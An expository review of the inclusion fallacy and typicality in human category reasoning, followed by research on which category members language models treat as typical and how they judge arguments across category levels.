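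Both models produce the inclusion fallacy, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Sloman's own evidence comes from arguments whose conclusions must be true if their premises are. People judged "All birds have ulnars, therefore all robins have ulnars" to be stronger than "All animals have ulnars, therefore all robins have ulnars." They also judged that a fact about all animals supported the same claim about mammals more strongly than about reptiles. Anyone applying inclusion would give all four arguments the highest possible score. Feature overlap can explain why people didn't, since robins share more features with birds than with animals in general.

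Perhaps some of these people didn't realise that robins are animals, or were using "animal" to mean "mammal". But Jönsson and Hampton report that the effects disappeared when Sloman added the inclusion relation to the arguments in a 1998 experiment. This suggests that people can use inclusion when they see it written down, but often don't think of it by themselves.

A later adaptation of that study gave a less clear-cut result. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Versus Similarity Relations in Known Categories*, Rajagopalan and Krishnan (2020) asked 49 people how probable a conclusion was, given a fact about a wider category. In one condition, they also stated the relation between the categories, for example that all pines are wood. People agreed with the conclusions much more when they saw this relation. Typicality still had an effect across the two conditions combined, but the size of the effect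 depended on whether people saw the relation. The researchers suspected that the kind of category mattered more than typicality.

### Sofas and uncomfortable handmade sofas

It is easy to overlook that ostriches are birds, because nothing in the word "ostrich" is a reminder. It is much harder to overlook that uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas. Jönsson and Hampton used 28 pairs of statements like this:

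- All sofas have backrests.
- All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests.

If a statement is true of all sofas, it must also be true of any particular kind of sofa. Yet when 21 students in London each judged one statement from every such pair, they accepted 72 per cent of the general statements and only 51 per cent of the specific ones. Jönsson and Hampton use the term "inverse conjunction fallacy" for believing a claim about a whole class more than the same claim about part of it.

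In that experiment, no single person had to contradict themselves, but in the next one, 21 other students saw both versions, about 18 sentences apart. When they accepted the general statement, they rejected the specific one 27 per cent of the time. In the 154 cases where they accepted both, they were more confident in the general statement 97 times and in the specific one 25 times.

The researchers also checked whether people accept the inclusion relation in these materials. A separate group of students agreed with 90 per cent of statements such as "All uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas". Six of the 28 statements were less clear, including "All futuristic fruit wagons are wagons", but leaving them out made almost no difference to the earlier results. The check makes widespread ignorance of the relation an unlikely explanation for the error, although it doesn't prove that everyone who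 made the error accepted the relation, because these were different students.

Placing the two statements side by side reduced the errors, but how much depended on the question. When students marked each statement true or false, they accepted the general one and rejected the specific one in 12 per cent of pairs. The opposite combination, which is consistent, occurred in 4 per cent. Without the six unclear items, the 12 per cent fell to 9, and the difference was no longer significant on the strictest test. When another group chose which statement was more likely to be true, they picked the general one 46 per cent of the time, the specific one 4 per cent, and called them equally likely 50 per cent. Asking which statement is more likely seems to lead people to compare how well each description fits, whereas judging each as true or false makes the contradiction easier to notice.

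Jönsson and Hampton attribute the fallacy to judging by similarity. Having a backrest is an important feature of sofas but not of uncomfortable handmade things, so people give it less weight when they combine the two into "uncomfortable handmade sofas". They then use that weight to judge whether all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests, instead of looking for exceptions.

Another possible explanation is that the extra words bring exceptions to mind. People asked about coins may think only of modern ones, and consider other materials only when the question mentions old Egyptian coins. Similarly, "jungle ravens" may remind them that animals often evolve colours that match their surroundings. This could well happen for some items, but people who have just thought of an exception should then reject the general statement too. Instead, people were slightly more likely to accept the general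 statement and reject the specific one when the specific one came first (23 per cent of pairs) than when it came second (17 per cent).

### Do people mean "all"?

One defence of people's answers is that they read "birds" as a generic, which allows exceptions such as ostriches. Jönsson and Hampton included "all" in their statements to rule out this reading.

Even "all" can be loose in ordinary speech. Cevolani and colleagues point out that people accept that all ducks lay eggs, although male ducks don't. To test whether stricter wording mattered, Jönsson and Hampton gave each of 69 students one of four wordings: "all", "all … always", "every single" or "100%". Overall, the students accepted 72 per cent of general statements and 60 per cent of specific ones. The gap was about 15 percentage points with "all" and "every single", and 10 with the other two wordings. The experiment was too small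 to show whether that difference was real, but no wording came close to removing the effect.

The generic reading may therefore account for part of the original result with robins and ostriches. It doesn't explain why people still commit the fallacy when the wording is explicit, even students who had just had a lesson on "every single". Those students may have slipped back into a looser reading, but a probability rating based on that reading is still a mistaken answer to the question they were asked.

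The original question is also ambiguous, because a "better reason for believing" a conclusion could mean one that raises its probability by more. On that reading, some answers to the arguments about robins might not be errors. The ambiguity does not affect the statements about lawyers and sofas, because they had no premises.

### A less probable guess that is closer to the truth

Cevolani and colleagues make a more ambitious defence. They accept that the claim about all birds is less probable, but argue that it can still be the better guess if the aim is to get as close as possible to the whole truth about birds. Avoiding error is not enough for that aim, since someone could avoid error by believing almost nothing. They measure closeness to the whole truth by truthlikeness, which the philosopher Karl Popper introduced to explain how one scientific theory can be nearer to the truth than another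 even if both are false. A claim gains truthlikeness from the true information it contains and loses it for the false information.

Their example is a bird enthusiast called Eve, who knows about robins, sparrows and penguins. She knows whether each of them flies, has wings and has a beak. She then learns that robins have a new feature, such as sesamoid bones, and compares two guesses:

- Robins, sparrows and penguins all have it.
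- Robins and penguins have it.

Both guesses include penguins, so any gain or loss from penguins cancels out, and only sparrows make a difference. Let *k* be the number of features, which is now four. A guess earns 1 point for a kind of bird if it gets all *k* features right, loses 1/*k* of a point if it is wrong about the new one, and gets nothing for a bird it leaves out. If *p* is the probability that sparrows have the new feature, including them raises the expected score when

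*p* − (1 − *p*)/*k* > 0, which is the same as *p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

With four features, the threshold is 0.2. Sparrows share three of the four features with robins, so Eve might put *p* at 0.75, in which case she should prefer the guess about all birds. Typicality also matters because robins are typical birds, so most other birds resemble them and are likely to pass the threshold.

This defence can explain the inclusion fallacy. Models that treat property induction as updating probabilities can't, because their probabilities are coherent and so never produce the fallacy, though they can reproduce the effects of similarity, typicality and diversity.

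Shafir and colleagues argued that the inclusion fallacy counts against explanations based on information, because people favour "lawyer" over the more informative "young lawyer". That argument is about how informative the categories are, so it doesn't refute a defence based on whole statements. A preference for informative statements fits both fallacies, because "Every single lawyer is conservative" contains more information than the same statement about young lawyers, just as "Linda is a feminist bank teller" contains more than "Linda is a bank teller".

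The low threshold, however, is largely due to how the score works. A correct guess about sparrows gains a full point, although Eve already knew three of their four features, while a wrong guess loses only a quarter of a point. If the score counted only the new feature, with equal gains and losses, the threshold would be 0.5. Sparrows would still meet it, but less typical birds might not. The threshold also falls as the number of features grows. With 19 features it would be 0.05, so knowing more about birds would justify much bolder guesses about an unknown feature.

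The students in the shopping-mall experiment were also rating probabilities, so answering with truthlikeness would be a mistake even if truthlikeness is a worthwhile aim. Shafir and colleagues mention that people who commit the conjunction fallacy sometimes regret it when reminded that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but never regret judging Linda more typical of feminist bank tellers. Someone who had deliberately chosen the more informative statement would have nothing to regret. This is an informal observation about a related fallacy, but it suggests that at least some people accept probability as the right standard.

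Sloman's results are even harder to explain with this defence. The arguments from birds to robins and from animals to robins have the same conclusion, and both premises make it certain, so neither argument's conclusion can be closer to the truth. Cevolani and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to the sofa example, where the general statement does contain more information, but they leave this and any experimental tests to future work.

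One such test would compare the conclusion about all birds with one about sparrows instead of ostriches. With a hundred kinds of birds instead of three, a guess about all birds gains from the 98 kinds other than robins and the bird in the competing conclusion. If most of those kinds pass the threshold, the gain is large whether the competing conclusion is about sparrows or ostriches. People aiming at truthlikeness should then prefer the conclusion about all birds to the one about sparrows almost as strongly as they prefer it to the one about ostriches. People judging by similarity should instead prefer the conclusion about sparrows, because sparrows are more like robins than the average bird is.

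## Which members language models treat as typical

When people misjudge claims about birds, they tend to be reasoning from typical birds such as robins. A language model could make the same mistakes if it also treats some birds as better examples than others. Researchers first looked for such differences in the probabilities that models give to sentences, and later asked models for ratings or examples.

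### Sentence probabilities

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested models such as GPT-2 and BERT, which predate chat assistants and could not reliably give ratings when asked. The researchers instead gave each model the words "A robin is a" and measured the probability it gave "bird" as the next word. They did this for all 565 items that Rosch's students had rated in 1975. The measured word is the same for every bird, so "emu" does not score lower just because it is a rare name.

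The rank correlations between these probabilities and the students' ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. Every model gave higher probabilities on average to the more typical half of the items, but the gap between the halves was smaller than in people's ratings. Larger models generally matched people better. However, a simple program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did nearly as well as some of the neural networks, so part of the match probably comes from memorised phrases.

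These correlations are a rough guide to what the models had learned. A model may give "bird" a lower probability after "A duck is a" because "waterfowl" could also follow. A model could also gain some of its correlation just by distinguishing the bat on Rosch's list from the actual birds.

Misra and colleagues also tested models on the finding that people extend a property from robins to all birds more readily than from penguins. They measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", using made-up words so that the models could not already know the answer. A model may repeat "can dax" because it has just read it, so they also measured the probability of a conclusion about an unrelated category, such as fruits, and of the original conclusion after a scrambled premise. These two controls accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the scores. After removing their influence,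 they again found only a modest match between the models and people.

### Ratings and kinds of dog

Chat models can give ratings directly. Heyman and Heyman found in 2024 that ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at .60 to .64, according to *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025). These correlations are well above those for sentence probabilities, although both the models and the method had changed, and below the average correlation of .89 between Rosch's ratings and those from San Diego.

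Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, and gave the same task to eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They ranked the answers by availability, a score that is higher for kinds that more people list and list earlier. The best model's top answer matched people's in 25 per cent of categories. For dogs, people's five most available answers were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. One model's top five had three of these, plus the beagle and the Siberian husky.

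The models sometimes invented kinds, so these comparisons leave out answers that never appear in a large collection of Italian text. The invented names extended familiar patterns, as "red California fir" does with the real "Douglas fir". The models also listed some real kinds that people did not. The largest model gave 26 real kinds of orchid, while people gave five.

The researchers then tested whether the model gave a higher probability to people's most available answer for each category than to their least available one, in a sentence such as "A shot glass is a type of glass". Guessing would be right half the time. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right in 73 per cent of categories for which people had listed at most five kinds, but in only 61 per cent of those with more than ten. In these larger categories, five of the eight models scored below 50 per cent. This test is less clean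 than Misra's because it scores the whole sentence, so an answer can score higher just because it is a common phrase.

Given a list of kinds belonging to one category, the eight models picked the right category in 84 to 98 per cent of cases when choosing among 187 narrow categories, such as fir, but in only 38 to 64 per cent when choosing among 12 wide ones, such as plant. A model that links firs to plants only weakly could easily fail to apply a claim about all plants to firs. But the narrow task was easier in one respect, since the name of a kind often contains the answer, as "Christmas fir" does. All eight models are also far weaker than the best models of 2026.

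### The one-word census

The largest body of evidence on current models comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which gave 105 models 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt up to eight times, in separate conversations and with no other instructions. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. After removing failed replies, Parikh had 78,348 answers.

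Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up the same share for tools. Rose and carrot each made up 92 per cent of the answers in their categories. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer had a share of at least 80 per cent. The median share for a category's top answer was 58 per cent. In some categories no answer was dominant, and the most common reptile had only 27 per cent. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

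The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement. Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first answer in each reply, and oak still made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when models could write more.

The top answer averaged 64 per cent across the 87 models from major developers and 56 per cent across the other 18, so small or unusual models do not explain this result either.

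People agree much less than the models do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates who had listed category members in a study published in 2004. The students' most common first answer averaged 36 per cent, against 69 per cent for the models, and the models agreed more than the students in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31 per cent of the students named oak as their first tree. Tomato was the first vegetable for 11 per cent of them, but none of the 44 models in an earlier round of the census named it. Countries were an exception, as 66 per cent of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Canada, Japan, France and others.

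The students are a narrow sample, and a more varied group would probably have agreed even less. Many of the 105 models share a developer, and some are versions of one another, so they aren't independent respondents.

### Scoring how unusual a model's answers are

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how improbable the answer is given what all the other models said. For an answer *a* to one prompt,

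*s*(*a*) = −log₂ [(*n*(*a*) + 1) / (*N* + *V*)],

where *n*(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of their answers, and *V* is the number of different answers to the prompt. The added 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

Suppose the other 104 models name 832 trees, of which 790 are oaks, and there are ten different kinds of tree in all. Another oak then scores −log₂(791/842), or about 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/842), or about 9.7 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability of the answer.

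A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The scores run from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Thirty-two per cent of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. Most of the unique answers that Parikh checked by hand were real members of the category, but a few were not, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Models from the leading American developers averaged 1.54, and models that hobbyists had adapted or given a persona averaged 2.50.

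A model can score high by varying its answers or by repeatedly giving the same unusual one. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 partly because it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, while most models said cheddar and apple. Departures from the most common answer also follow a pattern. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it chose mustard 91 per cent of the time.

### Why the most common word does not win

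The frequency of words in text seems to explain only part of why models name oaks and carrots. Parikh compared models' answers with word counts from several large collections of writing. Within a category, models tended to give common words more often, with an average rank correlation of .30. But the top answer was the most common word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables that models named. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would have averaged 12 per cent of answers instead of 63 per cent.

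The counts include every sense of a word, so they overstate the frequency of fruits such as the orange, as Uyeda and Mandler's counts did. That problem doesn't affect the potato. Text could still influence typicality through how often writers use a word *as an example* of its category, which a count of single words can't measure.

### Where in training the agreement arises

Some developers publish versions of a model from successive stages of training. Parikh ran the census on three such series. In each one, the model shifted most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Later stages, which use reward, had little effect. The base models already favoured the common answers to some extent, so fine-tuning seems to strengthen an existing tendency.

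Parikh found that the fine-tuning data for OLMo, one of these open models, includes an example written by another model that contains the word most models pick. OLMo starts giving that word at that stage of training. One model's habits may pass to another this way, but Parikh describes the link as a correlation. Testing it would require retraining OLMo without such examples.

Other papers disagree about which stage of training makes responses more alike. Parikh cites a 2026 paper in which Mingyi Liu uses a different measure and finds that responses become more alike when models are trained on preferences between answers, whether the preferences come from people or programs. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) also concludes that alignment reduces the diversity of models' concepts.

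Post-training doesn't always have the same effect. DeepSeek V3-0324 and DeepSeek V3.2 descend from the same base model, but in the earlier round of the census, V3-0324 gave the same answer in all four runs for 23 of 31 categories, while V3.2 often gave rare answers. V3.2 had both further training on text and a new method of training by reward, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. It does show that the text a base model first learned from doesn't alone determine which members its descendants will name.

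### Wording and format

The name used for a category can change how often models give a particular member. Diamond was the most common answer when Parikh asked for a gemstone, at 30 per cent, and its share rose to 88 per cent when he asked for a precious stone.

In the earlier round, the 44 models gave sapphire as their gemstone 26 per cent of the time, diamond 25, ruby 23 and emerald 16. The same models gave diamond as their precious stone 87 per cent of the time, leaving at most 13 per cent for sapphire. Jewellers sometimes use "precious stone" in a narrower sense that covers only diamonds, rubies, sapphires and emeralds, but this doesn't explain the drop because it still includes sapphires. Under regularity, the rule that narrowing a set never makes a remaining option less likely, sapphire's share should not have fallen. The models seem to associate diamonds more strongly with "precious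 stone" than with "gemstone".

Parikh also asked for "an unusual fruit". The 44 models gave 12 different fruits, compared with four when he asked for any fruit, but durian made up 44 per cent of the answers and rambutan 34 per cent, so durian is evidently the typical unusual fruit. The shift towards durian is consistent with inclusion, because apples don't count as unusual and durian can take some of their share.

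The format of the reply also affects the answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Parikh repeated 31 prompts but asked for the answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 categories and changed in three. For insects, it changed from ant to butterfly. Individual models sometimes changed their answers completely. GPT-5.6 Terra named mango as a fruit in 20 of 20 ordinary replies and apple in 20 of 20 JSON replies. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary replies, but always did in JSON.

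Parikh selected 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the most common one. In 53 per cent of them, asking for JSON changed how often the model gave that answer by more than chance would explain. A tester who asks about birds in one format and the crow family in another could therefore find an inconsistency caused by the format rather than the categories.

Models answer quite consistently when the wording and format are fixed. In *Forty Questions* (2026), Parikh used forty one-word answers from the census to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.1 per cent for guessing. When he ran 14 of the models again weeks or months later, their most common answers matched the earlier ones on 89 per cent of questions. Birds and reptiles were among the most useful categories for telling models apart, so models differ in which bird they name,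 and each tends to repeat its own choice. Pooling answers across models can hide these differences, so answers about birds and animals are better compared within each model.

### Nested prompts

The census includes several nested sets of categories, although Parikh did not design it to test inclusion. Mammals, birds, fish, insects and reptiles are all animals, dog breeds are kinds of mammal, trees are plants, and fruits are foods. Because the transcripts are public, anyone can check how each model's answers change from the wide category to the narrow one without rerunning the prompts. With eight answers per prompt, only a large change within one model would stand out from chance.

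Nike was the most common answer for a brand, and Toyota was the most common for a car brand, with 94 per cent. These answers don't conflict, because Nike doesn't make cars. It would be more revealing if a model named the elephant when asked for an animal but the dog when asked for a mammal, since an elephant is also a mammal.

A model that ranks two members differently in different categories is not contradicting itself if it is simply giving good examples. On Rosch and Mervis's account, a typical member shares many attributes with the other members of its category, so typicality depends on the category. Many animals live in water but few mammals do, so a dolphin could be a better example of an animal than a hedgehog is, but a worse example of a mammal. This does not explain a reversal in favourites, because someone who likes dolphins more than hedgehogs as animals has no obvious reason to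 prefer hedgehogs as mammals.

Naming an oak as an example of a tree doesn't show that a model likes oaks, and the census prompts don't mention preference. Models seem to answer differently when asked for a favourite. DeepSeek V3-0324 named the lion as an animal in all four early runs. *AI loves octopuses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the favourite animals of 22 models. The octopus was the most common answer, with 37 per cent, and the lion was not among the top five. The comparison is loose because the two sets of models are different. Still, the octopus is not a typical animal, so it would be a surprising winner if models chose favourites only by how readily an example comes to mind.

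## How language models judge arguments across category levels

Treating robins as better examples of birds than penguins is not a mistake, but a model could make one if it relied on typical members when judging arguments, as people do in the inclusion fallacy. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same arguments about blank properties. The arguments covered 11 of the 13 findings that Osherson and colleagues described in 1990, including the inclusion fallacy.

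### The test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The researchers built 792 pairs of arguments, with 24 pairs for each finding in each of three domains: mammals, birds and vehicles. For the inclusion fallacy, a pair might be "robins have property P, so all birds do" and "robins have property P, so ostriches do". For most findings, they kept the pairs for which the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest difference, so if an effect is missing, badly chosen examples are unlikely to be the reason.

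Han and colleagues excluded ten people who failed attention checks. The remaining 110 each compared 66 pairs on a six-point scale, which gave about nine ratings per pair. GPT-4 judged each pair once, after writing its reasoning. The researchers tried four prompts and reported the one that performed best, so GPT-4 may match the predictions slightly better than it would with an ordinary prompt.

They analysed the answers with a sign test, which counts how often someone prefers the predicted argument and ignores how strongly. If a finding did not hold, the answers should split about evenly. The table lists the domains where the split was too uneven to attribute to chance.

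| Finding | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | All three | All three |
| Premise typicality | All three | All three |
| Conclusion specificity | All three | All three |
| Diversity (conclusion about a whole category) | None; reversed for vehicles | Mammals and birds |
| Outside category (conclusion about one kind) | Birds and vehicles | None; reversed in all three |
| Inclusion fallacy | Vehicles | None; reversed for birds |

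GPT-3.5 showed few preferences, apparently because its answers often depended on which argument came first. When the researchers presented pairs in both orders in their 2022 paper, similarity, typicality and specificity seemed to have the expected effects. A bias towards the first or second argument can therefore hide a real preference.

GPT-4 followed premise typicality in every domain, so it treated a fact about robins as better evidence about birds than a fact about penguins. For birds, it did the opposite of the predicted inclusion fallacy, favouring the conclusion about a single kind of bird over the one about all birds, as category inclusion requires (p < .001). With 24 pairs, a p-value that low requires a split of at least 21 to 3.

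The results for the other two domains are less reassuring. The p-value was .06 for mammals, which corresponds to a split of 17 to 7, and .54 for vehicles, which corresponds to 14 to 10. Even if both splits favored the correct answer, GPT-4 committed the fallacy on about seven pairs of mammals and ten of vehicles. A nonsignificant result means only that the test found no reliable preference, whereas a consistent reasoner would have had one.

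People split evenly for birds, the domain of the original example, possibly because conclusions about whole categories contained the word "all", which leaves less room for reading "birds" as a generic. That can't be the full explanation, since people still made the error with "all sofas". The clear fallacy for vehicles may be less of an error than it looks, because the vehicles included skateboards, sleds and rockets. Someone who doesn't count a skateboard as a vehicle can consistently think that all vehicles have a property and skateboards don't.

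People and GPT-4 both did well on conclusion specificity, for example by favouring a conclusion about birds over one about animals, but judging by similarity also gives the right answer in these cases. The inclusion fallacy is a more useful test because similarity and inclusion favour different answers in it.

GPT-4's success with birds could still be due to caution about any claim that starts with "all". A second experiment supports this explanation. Han and colleagues had 610 people rate 1,168 single arguments from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was about one kind, such as doves, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model's did. For arguments from one kind of mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's.

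The researchers suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts. A chat version of GPT-3.5 gave a neutral answer or said the matter was difficult to determine in almost a quarter of its responses to arguments about whole categories. A model that gives low ratings to every claim about all birds would avoid the fallacy without using the fact that ostriches are birds. Comparing "all birds" with "all flightless birds" would be a better test, because a general tendency to rate "all" claims lower should affect both.

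Han and colleagues included the fallacy for completeness but doubted that it was a suitable target for a model, since a model that avoids the error reasons better but imitates people less accurately. They note that GPT-4's training text probably included the 1990 paper, although most of their own pairs were new. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, so these results describe an early version of GPT-4.

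### Why orangutans weaken an argument about bees

GPT-4 differed most clearly from people when an extra premise came from outside the category. For example, people are less convinced that bees share a property with flies when they are told that orangutans have it too. GPT-4 preferred the argument that included orangutans, and often explained in its written reasoning that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

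Neither preference is illogical in itself. If someone tests animals at random, finding another one with the property usually supports the conclusion. But people may assume that whoever chose the examples is trying to be helpful, and a helpful person would not mention orangutans to tell them something about insects.

The same assumption makes some sets of examples look like suspicious coincidences. Someone who hears "Austin, Dallas, Houston" will probably guess that the category is cities in Texas, although all three are also cities in the United States. Bayesian models capture this with the size principle. If a category *h* contains |*h*| members and someone picks *n* examples from it at random, the probability of getting those particular examples is

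P(examples | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|ⁿ.

There are 7 powers of two from 1 to 100, including 1, and 50 even numbers. The single example 2 therefore favours powers of two over even numbers by a factor of 50/7, or about 7. The examples 2, 16 and 4 together favour them by a factor of (50/7)³, or about 364.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models make this kind of inference, including GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers told each model that a computer program had produced certain numbers, such as 64 and 96, and asked whether the program would also produce another, such as 49. They used 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities, and checked which category best fitted the answers. They had human answers only for the numbers.

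When asked a plain question, the models showed no strong evidence of favouring the narrowest category, and gaps in their knowledge did not explain this. They became more sensitive to how narrow a category was when the prompt listed each number's properties, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. GPT-4o then came close to matching people. These models seem to know which categories a number belongs to but often don't use that knowledge unless the prompt states it. Similarly, people in Sloman's experiments stopped making errors once they saw the inclusion relation written down.

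### Passing a property down to members

An argument can also go from a category to its members, as in "dogs have the T9 hormone, so corgis have it". Psychologists call this property inheritance. If the premise is about all dogs, the conclusion follows because corgis are dogs, regardless of similarity. Sloman found that people nevertheless extend a property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins.

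Misra tested 31 early language models in *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models* on attributing properties to familiar things and extending properties to new ones. The models often succeeded in simple cases but struggled to do so robustly, which Misra takes as a sign that they relied partly on shallow cues.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate the effect of category inclusion from that of similarity. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of their 4,032 pairs matched a category with a member, and half with a non-member. Both halves included similar and dissimilar pairs.

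One of the two similarity measures was based on which of three things people picked as the odd one out. On this measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). A model that relied on category inclusion would infer that penguins, but not bees, share a property of birds, while one that relied on similarity would attribute the property to bees more readily than to penguins.

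On the pairs chosen with this measure, the four models' answers agreed with category inclusion 79 to 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time. But the probability of "yes" also correlated with similarity, at .59 to .68. Some of that correlation may come from inclusion, because members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do. However, the models were more likely to say yes to similar members than to dissimilar ones, which inclusion can't explain.

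Most of the models leaned towards "yes" for members and "no" for non-members, and similarity raised or lowered the probability. But Llama 3 also leaned towards "yes" for non-members that resembled the category. The models therefore seem to use both inclusion and similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people might do the same, with inclusion determining whether a property carries over and similarity determining how confident they are. Sloman's experiments could not show this because they did not include non-members.

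The researchers then looked for the part of each model's internal activity that represents membership. They ran the model on one pair, copied a small part of its activity into a run on another pair, and checked whether the answer changed. For example, copying activity from a pair with a member into a run with a non-member should change "no" to "yes". At the best location in each model, the answer changed as expected in 80 to 85 per cent of cases.

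The success rate fell to between 63 and 67 per cent on pairs where similarity was misleading, such as birds and penguins or birds and bees, so the activity that represents membership also carries information about similarity. The drop was only about 3 to 5 percentage points with the other measure, which is based on how words are used in text. The size of the overlap therefore depends on how similarity is measured.

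### Category relations inside the models

Training on text can produce this mixture without anyone teaching a model what a category is. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight things with made-up names and arranged them in a tree, so that things on nearby branches shared more properties. The categories existed only as patterns of shared properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

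The researchers also taught the models a new property for only one of the eight things. The models then gave that property a higher probability for that thing's nearest neighbour than they gave to properties of more distant things. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, similarly attribute the internal arrangement of nested concepts to how words appear together in text.

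Sobotka and colleagues' experiment shows how models could learn to treat robins and sparrows alike, but not that they can reason from "all birds" to "robins", because the property passed between neighbours on the same level. In these materials, items belonged to the same category exactly when they shared properties, so the result fits Sloman's account as well as it fits one based on categories.

Larger models showed a weaker effect when the amount of text stayed the same, possibly because they memorised the individual facts faster. Examples in the prompt could also override the grouping a model had learned in training, so when someone tests several questions in one conversation, earlier examples may change which animals the model treats as alike.

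Inclusion has a direction, unlike similarity, since all robins are birds but not all birds are robins. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for this direction with probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Their word pairs came from a lexical database and included links from a word to a more general one (dog to animal) and to a more specific one (dog to beagle).

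Swapping the words in a pair should turn a link to a more general word into a link to a more specific one, and vice versa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models, the probe's accuracy fell from 88 to 81 per cent after the swap for links to a more general word, and from 89 to 65 per cent for links to a more specific word. The probe could recover much of the direction, but not equally well both ways. These results show what a classifier can read from the model, and Diera and Scherp do not claim that the model uses the same information to choose its words.

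Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether models contain information about category hierarchies and whether that information influences their answers. They studied four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and five kinds of hierarchy, including organisms. They could identify the group directly above an organism from the model's internal activity in 75 to 90 per cent of cases. They then altered the activity so that it pointed to a different group. This made the new group more probable than the original in 65 per cent of cases in Llama 3.2 3B, but in only 12 per cent in Qwen3 14B. A model can evidently contain information that has little influence on its answers, at least along the directions that the researchers found.

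Even the information that is present can be inconsistent across levels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans (whales and dolphins), but then gave fish instead of mammals as the next group up. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) suggests that links across wider gaps between levels are harder to learn because the words have less context in common. For example, "gym" occurs in similar contexts to "building" but shares little context with "object".

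### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

Like similarity, beliefs about whether a conclusion is true can interfere with inclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, even if the premises are absurd. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats (assuming that there are canines). People tend to reject valid arguments like this because the conclusion is false, and to accept invalid ones when the conclusion is true.

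Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 1,280 two-premise arguments about nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true and half were false. The models had to classify each argument as valid or invalid. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, its accuracy was as follows.

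| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The researchers measure the bias as the average of the two gaps, 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, or 34.8 points. This bias fell to 9.6 points when the model reasoned step by step. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. Tests that require an immediate answer may therefore overstate how illogical a model is in ordinary use.

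Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a possible cause inside the models. They took a model's average internal activity when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid", which gave a direction representing validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using true and false statements. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarities for two comparison concepts were between −0.17 and 0.13.

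Adding the direction for truth could change a model's judgments of validity, and adding the direction for validity could change its judgments of truth, so the overlap has a causal effect. An adjustment that separated the two tasks reduced Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 34.8 points to 7.2 and left its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

This confusion can't directly explain typicality effects with blank properties, because nobody knows whether ostriches have property P. It matters more when the property is familiar. "All birds can fly, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument, but a model might reject it because penguins can't fly.

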